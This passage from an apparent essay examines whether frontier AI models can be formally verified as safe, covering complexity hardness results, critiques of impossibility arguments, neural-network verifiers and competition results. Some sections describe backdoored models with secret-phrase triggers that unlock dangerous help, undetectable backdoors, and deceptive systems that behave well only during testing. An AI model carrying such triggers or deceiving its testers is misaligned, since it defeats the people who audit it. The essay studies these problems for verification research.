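In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the input size at which OpenAI's algorithm first does anything other than try every assignment. The threshold is 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, for the version that achieves the stated bound, and 2^(10^10) variables for the simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper. The algorithm is therefore exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer's memory. These thresholds are specific to OpenAI's algorithm, and somebody may find another that improves on exhaustive search at smaller sizes.

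Even then, verification would probably not benefit, because turning a network into a 3-SAT formula takes so many variables. Other problems in NP have the same difficulty. Fortnow writes that the refutation gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, since translating it into 3-SAT increases the number of variables too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example in which a seemingly small increase cancels the gain. For a graph with n nodes, a natural way to express that a chosen set of nodes is connected uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n is already too much.

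For a neural network, the translation works as follows. On a real computer, the network's arithmetic is a circuit of logic gates that operate on bits. The standard method, the Tseitin encoding, introduces one variable for each bit of input and one for the output of each gate. For an OR gate with inputs x and y and output z, Brunner and colleagues list three clauses:

(not x or z) and (not y or z) and (x or y or not z).

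These force z to be true exactly when x or y is. Other gates get similar clauses, and a last group of clauses requires the network's output to violate the specification. The complete formula is satisfiable exactly when a bad input exists. The extra variables keep the clauses at a fixed length, which the new algorithms need. Substituting each gate's definition into the next would avoid these variables, but could make the clauses enormously long.

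An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes very roughly 1,000 gates, so the formula has about 13 million variables. If we ignore the hidden constant, the new bound comes to about 2^12,000,000 steps. The network's five inputs have only 160 bits between them, so running it on every possible input takes 2^160 runs. That is hopeless too, but it is incomparably less. (Reluplex needed far fewer steps than either, because it works with the network's linear pieces instead of its bits.)

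The gap is wider for language models. A model with 10 billion weights performs at least 10¹³ multiplications when it reads a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Even at only 100 gates per multiplication, the formula has 10¹⁵ variables, and the bound is about 2^(8 × 10¹⁴) steps. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 2^16,610, prompts of that length, so the exponent in the bound is almost 50 billion times larger than the exponent for trying every prompt. For the bound to be lower than the number of prompts at this size, the model could have no more than about one and a quarter gates per bit of input.

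### Whether P equals NP

P versus NP is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, posted on 3 December 2026, Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether from people or machines. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network with any weights, and he sees no good approach to that. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. On that view, Fortnow is in effect predicting that human mathematicians would not have solved the problem in several hundred years.

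The record of similar conjectures is a reason for caution. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published a note from two years earlier on why he believed some of them, including P ≠ NP and two about much easier problems. One was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³. For all three, he noted that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, though he did not count this as mathematical evidence. He had a better reason only for P ≠ NP, because a fast method for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP quickly. The other two conjectures have since fallen, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes a fourth. That paper treats such hypotheses as markers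 of what current algorithms can do, and advises researchers to try to refute them first.

P ≠ NP is therefore a safer assumption than a hypothesis about exact running times for anyone who argues from hardness that frontier models cannot be certified. But P ≠ NP does not give specific running times. It rules out a polynomial-time algorithm but not one that takes N^(log N) steps. Yao's warning that checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe also depends on an assumption about how quickly the running time grows, and ETH was the usual choice.

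Supporters of provable safety can't assume that the next refutation will lead to a usable verifier. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If the fastest method for 3-SAT took N¹⁰ steps, P would equal NP, but solving the language model's formula with 10¹⁵ variables would still take at least 10¹⁵⁰ steps.

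## Does it follow that no frontier model can be certified safe?

The hardness theorems concern verifiers in general, so an argument that nobody can certify a frontier model needs further premises. Yao states them more explicitly than most authors. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As AI systems become more capable, the error rate that society will accept falls towards zero.
2. Checking that a system's error rate is below such a strict limit is coNP-complete.
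3. For highly capable systems, the worst case is the one that matters.

Therefore nobody can verify these systems to the standard that society will demand.

Yao takes the first premise from safety engineering, where an F-N curve limits how often accidents of a given size may happen. The rule is F · N^α ≤ k, where N is the number of deaths, F is the highest acceptable frequency, and k and α are constants with α at least 1. When α = 1, an accident that kills a thousand times as many people must be a thousand times rarer. For high-impact AI, Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion. Even that may be too lax, since a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days at that rate.

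The proof of the second premise covers less than the argument needs. It turns a formula with m letters into a system that reads m bits and acts safely exactly when they make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if the formula is true under every setting, and otherwise it fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs, so the proof works only when the accepted error rate is below 2^−m. If that rate is one in a billion, m can be at most 29, and a laptop can try all 2^29 inputs (about 537 million). For longer inputs, the theorem does not apply at that rate, although Yao claims that one in a billion lies in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 16,610 bits, so the theorem would apply only if the accepted error rate were below 2^−16,610.

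A different construction would make a limit of one in a billion hard to check again. If a system is built to fail on exactly as many inputs as the limit permits, one more failure puts it over. But the hard cases are then systems whose error rate is almost exactly at the limit, and it matters little which side they are on. The second premise is correct when the limit is exactly zero, as a universal property requires.

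Yao also claims that there is almost nothing to certify, because robustly safe networks, which stay safe when their inputs change slightly, have zero volume in the space of all possible weights. The proof takes a safe network and shifts its weights so that its safety margin shrinks. But the proof also assumes that the margin changes continuously with the weights. If a network's margin is larger than it needs to be, it is therefore still large enough after any sufficiently small shift. Such a network is surrounded by other robustly safe networks, which together have positive volume.

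### Every verifier and every model

The third premise has to connect a theorem about all networks to a conclusion about one. If P and NP differ, the theorem establishes this:

for every fast verifier, there is a network that it gets wrong.

The conclusion is a different statement:

there is a frontier model that nobody can prove safe.

The network in the theorem can be different for each verifier. It may be a logical formula encoded as a network, and it need not resemble anything a developer would want to release. A developer has one model to certify and can use any method that works on it.

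Strictly speaking, complexity theory doesn't define how hard a single yes/no question is. For any given model, either a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "unsafe" gives the right answer immediately. A developer wants a proof, which could be extremely long, but the theorems don't show that it must be. If NP and coNP differ, some safe networks lack short proofs, where "short" means that the length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This sets no minimum length for a proof about any one network.

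Proving that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that a single case of it is hard, though it is easy to assume so by accident. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (Young, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete to determine whether a set of ambiguous rules has a consistent interpretation. It then suggests testing AI systems by their speed, because one that answers too quickly cannot have checked its interpretation completely. But the paper's example has only three rules (be helpful, be honest, protect privacy) with two possible meanings each, and a computer can check all eight combinations in well under a millisecond.

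Cryptographers do rely on single instances being hard, such as factoring the number in one particular 2,048-bit key. Their evidence is that people have long tried and failed to factor numbers generated in the same way, since nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard. A comparable case against certifying frontier models would need evidence that the networks training produces are hard to verify.

Yao anticipates the objection that worst cases may be rare. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, is slow in the worst case, but programmers use it because it is fast in practice. Yao thinks AI is different because a capable system with bad goals will search for the unusual situations in which its constraints fail. A single failure could also be irreversible, and a deceptive system may behave well only during testing. These are mostly reasons to worry about the worst input, whereas the hardness comes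 from the worst network. A proof that a property holds for every input already covers the worst one. Reluplex's proofs for the aircraft controller, for example, hold even if an opponent chooses the intruder's course, as long as it stays within the region that the requirement covers. The worst network matters only if someone or something has shaped the network to defeat the verifier.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* grants that the hardness theorems are worst-case results, but argues that worst-case analysis is still appropriate for general guarantees because these have to hold even in rare and difficult cases. However, safety requires a guarantee that holds for one model in all circumstances, while the theorems rule out a fast procedure that works for all models. One of the paper's own examples illustrates the difference. Checking systems against requirements written in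 linear temporal logic, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP or coNP. Yet this is a form of model checking, which, as Yao notes, engineers have used successfully on hardware and software for decades.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal describes the obstacle as a trilemma in which a verifier can be any two of sound, complete and fast, but not all three. Reluplex is sound and complete but can take exponential time. A verifier that calculates rough bounds on a network's outputs can be sound and fast, but it will fail to certify some safe networks. A verifier that passes every model is fast and complete but unsound, so a pass is no evidence of safety. Agarwal classes benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, as fast but unsound.

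If P and NP differ, the trilemma follows directly from the hardness of verification. Engineers can still choose which property to give up, and they often give up completeness. A type checker, which looks for mistakes in a program before it runs, will reject a program that adds a number to a word even if that line could never run. Agarwal notes that abstract interpretation, an established method of analysing software, is incomplete by design. When such a tool rejects correct code, the programmer rewrites the code.

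Any sound verifier will fail to certify some safe models. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model gives a forbidden answer if the verifier certifies it, and only allowed answers otherwise. A sound verifier therefore cannot certify the model, even though the model is safe as a result.

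*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) uses a similar construction to show that people can sometimes prove what such a system can't. Its simplest example is a program that queries an AI system about whether the program itself will stop, and runs forever if the output is yes. A system that never makes a false claim can't output yes, so the program stops, and anyone who trusts the system can prove it. The paper concludes that, under its own strict definitions of "safe" and "trusted", a system that is both cannot match people on every problem. In both examples, the verifier fails on a program built around the verifier itself, which an honest developer has no reason to build.

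### A verifier that can only ask questions

Agarwal's second theorem is that no sound and fast verifier is complete, because such a verifier can examine only finitely many inputs. This would hold even if P equalled NP. Agarwal's example is a model with a single parameter θ that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. The model counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, which means θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that tries no input in that range gets the same outputs from both. It must not certify the misaligned model (θ = 0.06), so it must also reject the aligned one (θ = 0.04).

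Agarwal also calculates how wide a range of aligned models a verifier must wrongly reject. If it tries n inputs, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, and at least one gap is at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the limit for θ lies in the middle of that gap, the verifier can't distinguish the aligned models just below the limit from the misaligned ones just above it. It therefore wrongly rejects a range of aligned models at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine inputs, that is at least 0.05.

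This reasoning works for verifiers that have access only to inputs and outputs. But Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the model itself, and the proof doesn't use that access. A verifier that reads the parameter can settle the question by comparing 0.04 with 0.05.

In this example, even a verifier restricted to queries needs only one query, at x = 0.05. The output is 1 if θ is below 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the verifier wrongly rejects only the model with θ exactly 0.05. The bound of 1/(2(n + 1)) arises because the proof sets the limit after the verifier's inputs are fixed, as if the verifier had not been given the specification.

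The proof would be hard to extend to verifiers that read the weights, because the extended proof would also show that P and NP differ. Deciding whether a ReLU network is safe on every permitted input is in coNP, so if P equalled NP, a fast verifier for this problem could be both sound and complete.

Agarwal reports an experiment as confirmation of the theorem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The verifier used interval bound propagation, which calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. It certified areas of up to 49% of that square of inputs. For areas of 64% or more, it reached no conclusion, and for the whole square it could guarantee only that the output was at least 0.0002.

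But interval bound propagation reads the weights and makes no queries, and it fails here because its ranges are too loose. The 32 units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 linear regions, so solving at most 529 linear programs would determine exactly whether this network meets the requirement.

The theorem does matter to an outside auditor who can send prompts to a model but has no access to its weights.

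### Machines that can run any program

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the construction described earlier for Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. They then assume that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, can simulate every possible program, and that its input, which describes the state of the world, can contain any of those programs. Under these assumptions, the undecidability applies even to a single machine, so a developer can't avoid it by having only one machine to certify.

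But a machine that fits this assumption can be proved unsafe without a verifier. Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that its language includes an operation that harms people, so someone can give it a program that uses the operation, and the machine will run it. Whether a given input leads to harm is still undecidable. Alfonseca and colleagues want a control system that blocks exactly the harmful runs and permits all the others, which again requires completeness.

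The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge published a reply to the paper. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras's theorem. Developers could build a superintelligence that does not execute arbitrary programs, and they can write code in ways that make it easier to verify. CSER accepts that such systems may still be too complex to predict in practice. It also mentions that researchers have formally verified an operating system. Operating systems run whatever programs their users choose, so a proof about one has to concern what the system allows those programs to do.

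Alfonseca and colleagues had considered restricted programs but rejected them. They thought formal verification suited tasks such as train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. They also used very small programs to suggest how hard it would be to analyze a large one. A Turing machine with five states is far simpler than any AI system, yet in 2016 researchers still had about 40 such machines that they believed would run forever but had not proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a computer-checked proof that covers every five-state machine. This was possible even though no algorithm can determine whether machines of every size halt.

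Melo and colleagues accept that the general problem is undecidable and conclude that safety should come from how a model is built. One of their designs adds a program that checks each output against the specification. If an output violates it, the system instead returns a fixed output that the specification allows. If the model always stops, the combined system satisfies the specification on every input, and the proof does not depend on the model's internals.

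The same method works on the networks from the hardness proofs. If the output y of such a network must not exceed a limit c, one extra unit that replaces y with

c − ReLU(c − y)

caps the output at c and leaves smaller values unchanged. The new network provably respects the limit, and nobody has had to find out whether the old one did.

A filter needs a specification that a computer can evaluate quickly for one output at a time. This excludes requirements that compare different runs of a model, such as non-interference. Melo and colleagues expect the main difficulty in practice to be writing the specification.

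### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* treats fixed systems and self-modifying ones separately. For a fixed, finite system, the paper concedes that exhaustive search could in principle settle whether the system is aligned. Its undecidability result for finite systems concerns a certificate that covers all possible hardware configurations at once. That result rests on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. A developer who knows what hardware the model runs on does not need a certificate that covers every configuration.

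The paper also relies on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. It doesn't follow that a claim that a particular model is safe is one of these statements. If the claim covers only finitely many prompts and is true, it always has a proof, though the proof may be very long.

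The argument about self-modification is more serious, because a certificate applies only to the version that was checked. The paper models self-modification as a computable function that turns one version's code into the next's. For a broad class of such functions, it proves that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification. It concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a permanent certificate.

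This theorem, too, is about a single algorithm that works for all systems. If the code of the new version exists before it runs, a developer can require a proof about that version and keep using the old one until the proof arrives. The paper discusses a similar arrangement called proof-carrying code, in which the system has to wait after each change and can't take safe actions whose proofs would be too long. A developer can also permit only modifications from a small fixed set, and the paper acknowledges that its theorem may then no longer apply.

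The paper also argues that people can't delegate the checking to another AI system. A supervisor able to check a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. But the supervisor doesn't have to be a general AI if the system it supervises must supply proofs. The 300-line Metamath checker is far simpler than the AI systems whose proofs it could check, and people can inspect it.

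### A test for every submitted model

One practical conclusion still holds despite these objections. If P and NP differ, no fast test can give a regulator the correct answer for every model a developer might submit, even if the models are all ordinary ReLU networks.

A hostile submitter can exploit this. Yao sketches a model with a hidden trap that depends on the secret key of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Verifying that model would be as hard as breaking the cryptography. A simpler version uses a function h that is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The submitter picks a secret phrase p and builds a model that gives dangerous help whenever a prompt contains a phrase whose value under h equals h(p). An inspector who reads the weights may find h(p) but can't work out the phrase. With a suitable h, the inspector also can't distinguish this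 model from a harmless one that stores a value no phrase produces.

The worst-case network does matter here, because someone has chosen it to defeat the verifier. The adversary could also be an AI system that helped build the model, in which case Yao's warning about deception would be relevant.

A regulator can avoid this contest by requiring a safety proof with every model, because no valid proof exists for a model with a trap. The drawback is that honest developers can't release a safe model unless they find a proof. But they have an advantage over the inspector because they choose the architecture and training, and can change both if the first attempt at a proof fails.

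## Are trained networks as hard to verify as the worst case?

The hardness theorems do not establish how hard it is to verify trained networks. For other NP-hard problems, the instances that arise in practice are often far easier than the worst case.

### SAT solvers

Satisfiability is one example, since engineers who check chips and software routinely solve formulas with millions of variables. Most of the programs they use, called SAT solvers, rely on conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and then guesses the next. Suppose a large formula contains the clauses (not A or B), (not A or C) and (not B or not C), and the solver sets A to true after guessing fifty other variables. B and C must then be true, which makes (not B or not C) false. The solver traces this conflict to its causes and finds that the fifty earlier guesses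 did not contribute to it. It therefore adds the clause "not A" and never tries A = true again, which rules out half of all possible settings of the variables. Most real conflicts depend on several guesses, and the new clause then rules out that combination.

The method works well when a few letters are enough to explain each conflict. This is common in formulas that describe circuits, since engineers build circuits from modules with few connections between them. Formulas without such structure can be too hard for the best solvers. Examples include random formulas with fewer than a thousand letters and formulas that encode breaking a good cipher.

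Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog in December 2026 that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work fine on the problems people care about. A month earlier, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he predicted that no version of the algorithm that refuted ETH will beat CDCL in practice. He also found it hard to think of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still need P = NP to solve.

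This may not carry over to neural networks. Unlike a circuit, which engineers design, a trained network has weights that nobody designed, so it may not have the kind of structure a solver can exploit.

### Branch and bound

The leading network verifiers use a method called branch and bound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe its main variants. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how it works:

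y = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

The specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. (The true maximum is 1, at x = 0.)

1. Bound: the verifier calculates a range for each unit. ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. If these ranges were independent, y could be as large as 2, so the verifier can't yet certify the network.
2. Branch: the verifier picks a unit that can be either on or off, here ReLU(x), and considers the two cases separately.
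3. Bound again: if the unit is off, x is at most 0 and y = x + 1, which is at most 1. If the unit is on, x is at least 0 and y = 1 − x, which is also at most 1. Both cases satisfy the specification, so the proof is complete.

In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting cases whose bounds are too loose. It stops when it has proved every case, found an input that violates the specification, or run out of time. With unlimited time and exact arithmetic, the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

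Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The ranges in step 1 don't reflect that both units depend on the same x. A method called CROWN keeps some of this information by enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines. Any line λx with λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x). With λ = 1/2, we get y ≤ (x + 1) − 2 · (x/2) = 1, which proves the specification without any splitting. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes and calculates bounds for thousands of cases at once on a GPU. Another verifier, NeuralSAT, uses clause learning, a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds an impossible combination of on and off units, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

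Only units that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others need splitting. Researchers call these units unstable, and k of them give at most 2^k cases. In the network that Soltanalian builds from a formula, every unit is unstable because each input ranges from 0 to 1. When the specification covers only slight changes to one image, a trained image classifier usually has far fewer unstable units, because such changes move most units too little to switch them.

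### Competition results

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. All tools run on rented computers of equal cost, with at most one GPU.

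Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had every year since 2021, and NeuralSAT came second.

The 2026 regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances (94%). It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. The table below lists some of the regular benchmarks.

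| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Property | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten requirements on the advisories | 186 | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same verdict for a sentence and its paraphrases | 1,080 | 20 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after slight changes to an image | 200 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after slight changes to an image | 200 | 100 seconds |
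| VGG16 | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all of an image's pixels | 18 | 20 minutes |

Ladner and colleagues also entered results for SuperSimple, a deliberately simple baseline that searches for a counterexample and then calculates bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 instances, but only 544 of these were proofs, so most of the winner's proofs needed more than these two steps.

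The 94% is not a success rate for trained networks in general, because participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which ones to include, and the two small sentence classifiers supply almost a third of the instances. The organisers also can't check most proofs. They test each counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no comparable test for an answer of "safe" and can show it is wrong only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT lost points on 94 instances for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN on one. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring tools to supply proofs that others can check.

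Some trained networks remain hard to verify even at this size. One 2026 benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be robust in a way that verifiers can prove. The verifier α,β-CROWN tried 10,000 properties on each, with 1,000 seconds per property, and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000. Widening one classifier raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. For another pair, trained to withstand larger input changes, the share was 1.3% at both widths, so size alone doesn't determine the difficulty.

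Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that some stable units become unstable, without changing its output for any input. The rewritten network is harder to verify, even though it satisfies the property exactly when the original does.

### From small networks to language models

A proof about one of the vision transformers covers every version of an image in which each of the 3,072 colour values changes by at most one step out of 255. There are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, such versions, far more than anyone could test, but they are only about one in 10⁵⁹³² of all images of that size. Proofs that cover a network's whole range of inputs are mostly limited to networks with very few inputs. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark requires a property to hold for every state of simple control systems with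 only two to six state variables.

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to chatbot safety. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other concerns medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which is the classifier's only input. The proof covers the classifier for every point in a box around the sentence and its paraphrases. It doesn't cover the language model, so an unexpected paraphrase may fall outside the box.

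Transformers are harder to verify than ordinary ReLU networks of similar size. The team that proposed the vision transformers kept them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, attribute much of the difficulty to softmax attention, in which the weight on each token depends on the scores of all the others. A verifier usually knows only a range for each score. *Vertex-Softmax* gives a fast way to calculate the exact worst case over these ranges, which makes the bounds much tighter. For a small model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the share of images certified at one level of allowed change rose from 20% to 78%. For a similar model that distinguishes all ten digits, the share at the same level was 1.2%.

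Longer inputs make verification even harder. In a test on synthetic attention problems, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi certified 18% of cases with four tokens, under 1% with 16 tokens and none with 32 or more. At 32 tokens, the strongest attack they tried still left a positive safety margin on average, so many of the uncertified cases may have been safe.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, appears to be among the largest transformers with any verified property. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) verified that its smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token when the embeddings of a prompt, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens, change slightly. The changes were typically only 3–7% as large as the change needed to reach the nearest other token, so the result covers a single prompt plus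 many embeddings that no user can type. Running the model once on that prompt would establish the same thing for anyone who only cares about what users can type.

The result is also not quite a proof, because Zhang and colleagues estimate one of the error terms from samples and double it for safety instead of using the guaranteed bound, which is looser. Their strict proofs concern which token a part of the first layer attends to most. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per case.

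A frontier model with a trillion parameters would be about 2,800 times as large as that network, but the property to be verified differs even more. A chatbot's specification has to cover at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts, rather than one prompt and the inputs close to it, and hardly any part of the model can be expected to behave in only one way across that range.

More hardware would help with only part of this. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a network's weights between two GPUs and reduced peak memory by 34–39% without changing the bounds. But loose bounds get looser from layer to layer, and large language models have dozens of layers. When they used interval bounds, which take less computation, for some layers, the final bounds were off by about 5 for a network with four layers and by almost 800 for one with six.

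### Adding noise to a hard network

The networks in the hardness proofs have exact weights such as 1/3 and 2/3, and the reductions depend on terms that cancel. Training leaves somewhat random weights, so one might hope that this alone makes trained networks easier to verify. The simplex method for linear programming is a precedent. It takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but in 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes it fast on average.

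Soltanalian's main theorem shows that noise doesn't have this effect on ReLU verification. An adversary first chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier has an expected running time that is polynomial for every network the adversary might choose, unless NP is contained in BPP. (BPP is the class of problems that an algorithm using random numbers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists think it does not contain NP.)

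The proof relies on the gap in Håstad's theorem between networks whose maximum output is m/3 and networks whose maximum is at most 3m/10, where m is the number of clauses. Soltanalian sets the limit halfway between these values, so the maximum is always at least m/60, or about 0.017m, from the limit. The random errors shift the output by a total of at most about 0.009m on average. Both quantities grow in proportion to m, and the sum of many independent errors is rarely far from its average, so the noisy network has the same correct answer as the original with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). For m = 64, the smallest case the proof allows, this is more than 99.96%.

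The guarantee depends on the wide gap. If an unsatisfiable formula has only one clause that must fail, the distance to the limit stays the same as the network grows, but the total effect of the noise increases. Soltanalian tested this numerically by finding the noise level at which the guarantee holds half the time. That level fell from about 0.001 for a network with 32 ReLU units to below 0.00001 for one with 4,096.

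Soltanalian stresses that the theorem does not establish how hard typical trained networks are to verify. It concerns networks close to one that an adversary chose, and there is no reason to think that training produces such networks. Soltanalian also names conditions under which verification might still be fast, including few unstable units and safety margins that result from training. The theorem does rule out one explanation for why current verifiers succeed, which is that any network with slightly random weights is easy to verify.

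### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the earlier example of a model with a secret phrase, an inspector who read the weights would notice that the model calculates the function h and could ask what it was for. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a backdoor need not leave even this trace.

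"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" has two main results. The first is that if unforgeable digital signatures exist, a trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody who can only query it can efficiently find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The second covers inspectors who have the weights and the training data. For networks trained with a method called random Fourier features, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one, assuming that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. Cryptographers base some encryption meant to withstand quantum computers on closely related problems.

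The result about inspectors with full access also limits what honest trainers can prove. Suppose a fast, sound verifier could certify a tenth of the honest networks as robust, meaning that tiny changes to an input never alter its label. The backdoor lets its owner alter any input's label with a tiny change, so the verifier would certify none of the backdoored networks. It could then efficiently distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. A fast, sound verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all of the honest networks, even if they are robust. The honest trainer can't supply a proof either, because the trainer knows nothing that isn't already in the weights and the data.

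This result shows hardness for typical networks, which the reductions from 3-SAT do not. But it applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes. The dishonest trainer cheats only when choosing those weights, so a customer can prevent this attack by generating them independently. It is an open question whether a similar result holds for the way developers train frontier models. If it does, an honest developer would have to train the model differently to prove it robust.

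### Hard problems inside a capable model

Even an honest model may contain hard instances just because it is capable. Suppose a chatbot can reliably check whether a given true/false setting of a formula's letters makes the formula true. Let F be a formula with 1,000 letters, and let X contain every prompt that presents F together with some setting. The specification is that the chatbot never replies "true" to a prompt in X. The chatbot meets it exactly when no setting makes F true. A verifier that could quickly decide every specification of this kind for this one chatbot would therefore solve 3-SAT for every formula that fits into a prompt. Having only one model to certify doesn't help the developer here, because the hardness comes from the specification.

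Nobody needs to prove that specification, however. A more relevant prompt would ask for instructions for making a pathogen, on condition that the setting satisfies F. If the chatbot complies whenever such a condition is met, it will also comply when the formula is just (A or B or C), and that easy prompt is enough to prove the model unsafe. If the chatbot refuses regardless of the condition, a proof of this can ignore F. The verifier would have to find out whether F is satisfiable only if the solutions to F triggered dangerous behaviour and nothing easier to find did. A planted backdoor works like this, but there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce one.

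Requirements that a model's answers be correct are harder to separate from the hard problems because they include the hard instances themselves, as in Sirri's theorem about networks trained to solve 3-SAT. For example, a developer might require that a chatbot never call a formula unsatisfiable when it has a solution, or never declare a program secure when it has a security flaw. Developers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing the requirement. If the chatbot may claim that a formula is satisfiable only when it also gives values for the variables that make the formula true, a short program can check each answer.

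## Can a model be trained or designed to be easy to verify?

The hardness proofs use networks that are especially difficult to verify. A developer can choose which network to build, and needs only one that does its job and has a short proof that it is safe.

Some networks are easy to verify. One example is a chatbot that answers every prompt with the same refusal, but nobody would use it. The question is how much performance a developer has to give up to get a useful network that a verifier can handle.

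Training alone can make a network much easier to verify. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) compared two networks with the same seven-layer architecture that label small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with ten classes. The specification was that the label stays correct when each colour value changes by at most 2 steps out of 255. The first network was trained on images altered by an attacker. It labelled 88.67% of unaltered test images correctly and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.41%, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove the specification for any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. The second network was also trained to be verifiable. The verifier proved the specification for 65.08% of images, but the network labelled only 79.21% of unaltered images correctly.

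### Interval bound propagation

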